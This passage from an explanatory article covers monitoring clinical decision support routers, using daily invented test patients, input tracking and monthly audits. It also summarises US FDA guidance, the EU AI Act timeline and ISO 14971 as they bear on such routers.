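Counting selections works badly for modules that are rarely selected. If the router normally selects the dissection module twice a week, a week with no selections happens by chance about 13% of the time. Three empty weeks in a row are unlikely to be chance (0.25%). A better check is to send an invented patient record with obvious signs of dissection through the live router every day, marked so that nobody treats it as real. If the router doesn't select the module, the owner gets a message that day. The amiodarone fault was found in much the same way, when the alert failed to appear for several test patients.

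The inputs also need monitoring. In one of the 2018 cases, an analyst noticed a sudden drop in prescriptions for one brand of an epilepsy drug. Doctors had switched to a new brand that was missing from the alert's list. A router's team could track how often the left-arm pressure is blank, how many cases take the fallback route, and how often staff override each module. Dinc and Ardic also recommend tracking overrides for agents.

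The number of times the router selects a module can stay steady even if it selects the module for the wrong patients, so the team should keep auditing a small sample of selected and skipped cases each month. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions in one blood-pressure alert. The researchers traced the causes mainly through chart review and comments from clinicians.

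### Rules that affect routers

In the United States, some decision support software is not legally a medical device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version in January. Two points matter for routing.

The first concerns the trigger's inputs. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, or patterns or signals from signal-acquisition devices. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* adds that software relying only on discrete measurements generally qualifies. A trigger that uses one recorded blood pressure is therefore more likely to qualify than one that analyses the continuous pressure wave. One that looks for a trend across many readings may be harder to classify.

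The number of options the clinician sees also matters. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For the constructed patient, both a heart attack and a dissection are plausible, so a router that showed only the heart-attack module's advice would fit this policy poorly.

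*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the guidance does not specifically mention AI. In August 2026 the FDA issued a separate discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and it covers monitoring after release. The FDA proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). By that measure, a router that sends patients straight to a chatbot would carry more risk than one that suggests modules to a doctor. The paper sets no requirements. The FDA asked for comments on it and has received more than 500 responses, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

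If a router counts as a device, its maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan lists the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The plan could cover an updated code list or a retuned threshold, with a minimum recall for each module as the test.

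The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies its high-risk requirements from August 2, 2027 to AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this date to August 2028, so developers should check which date is in force.

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to keep collecting information after release and to review their risk assessment when they learn something new. If a monthly audit finds that the router missed a dissection, the team should go back to the hazard table and check whether it was too optimistic about how often the error happens and who would catch it.
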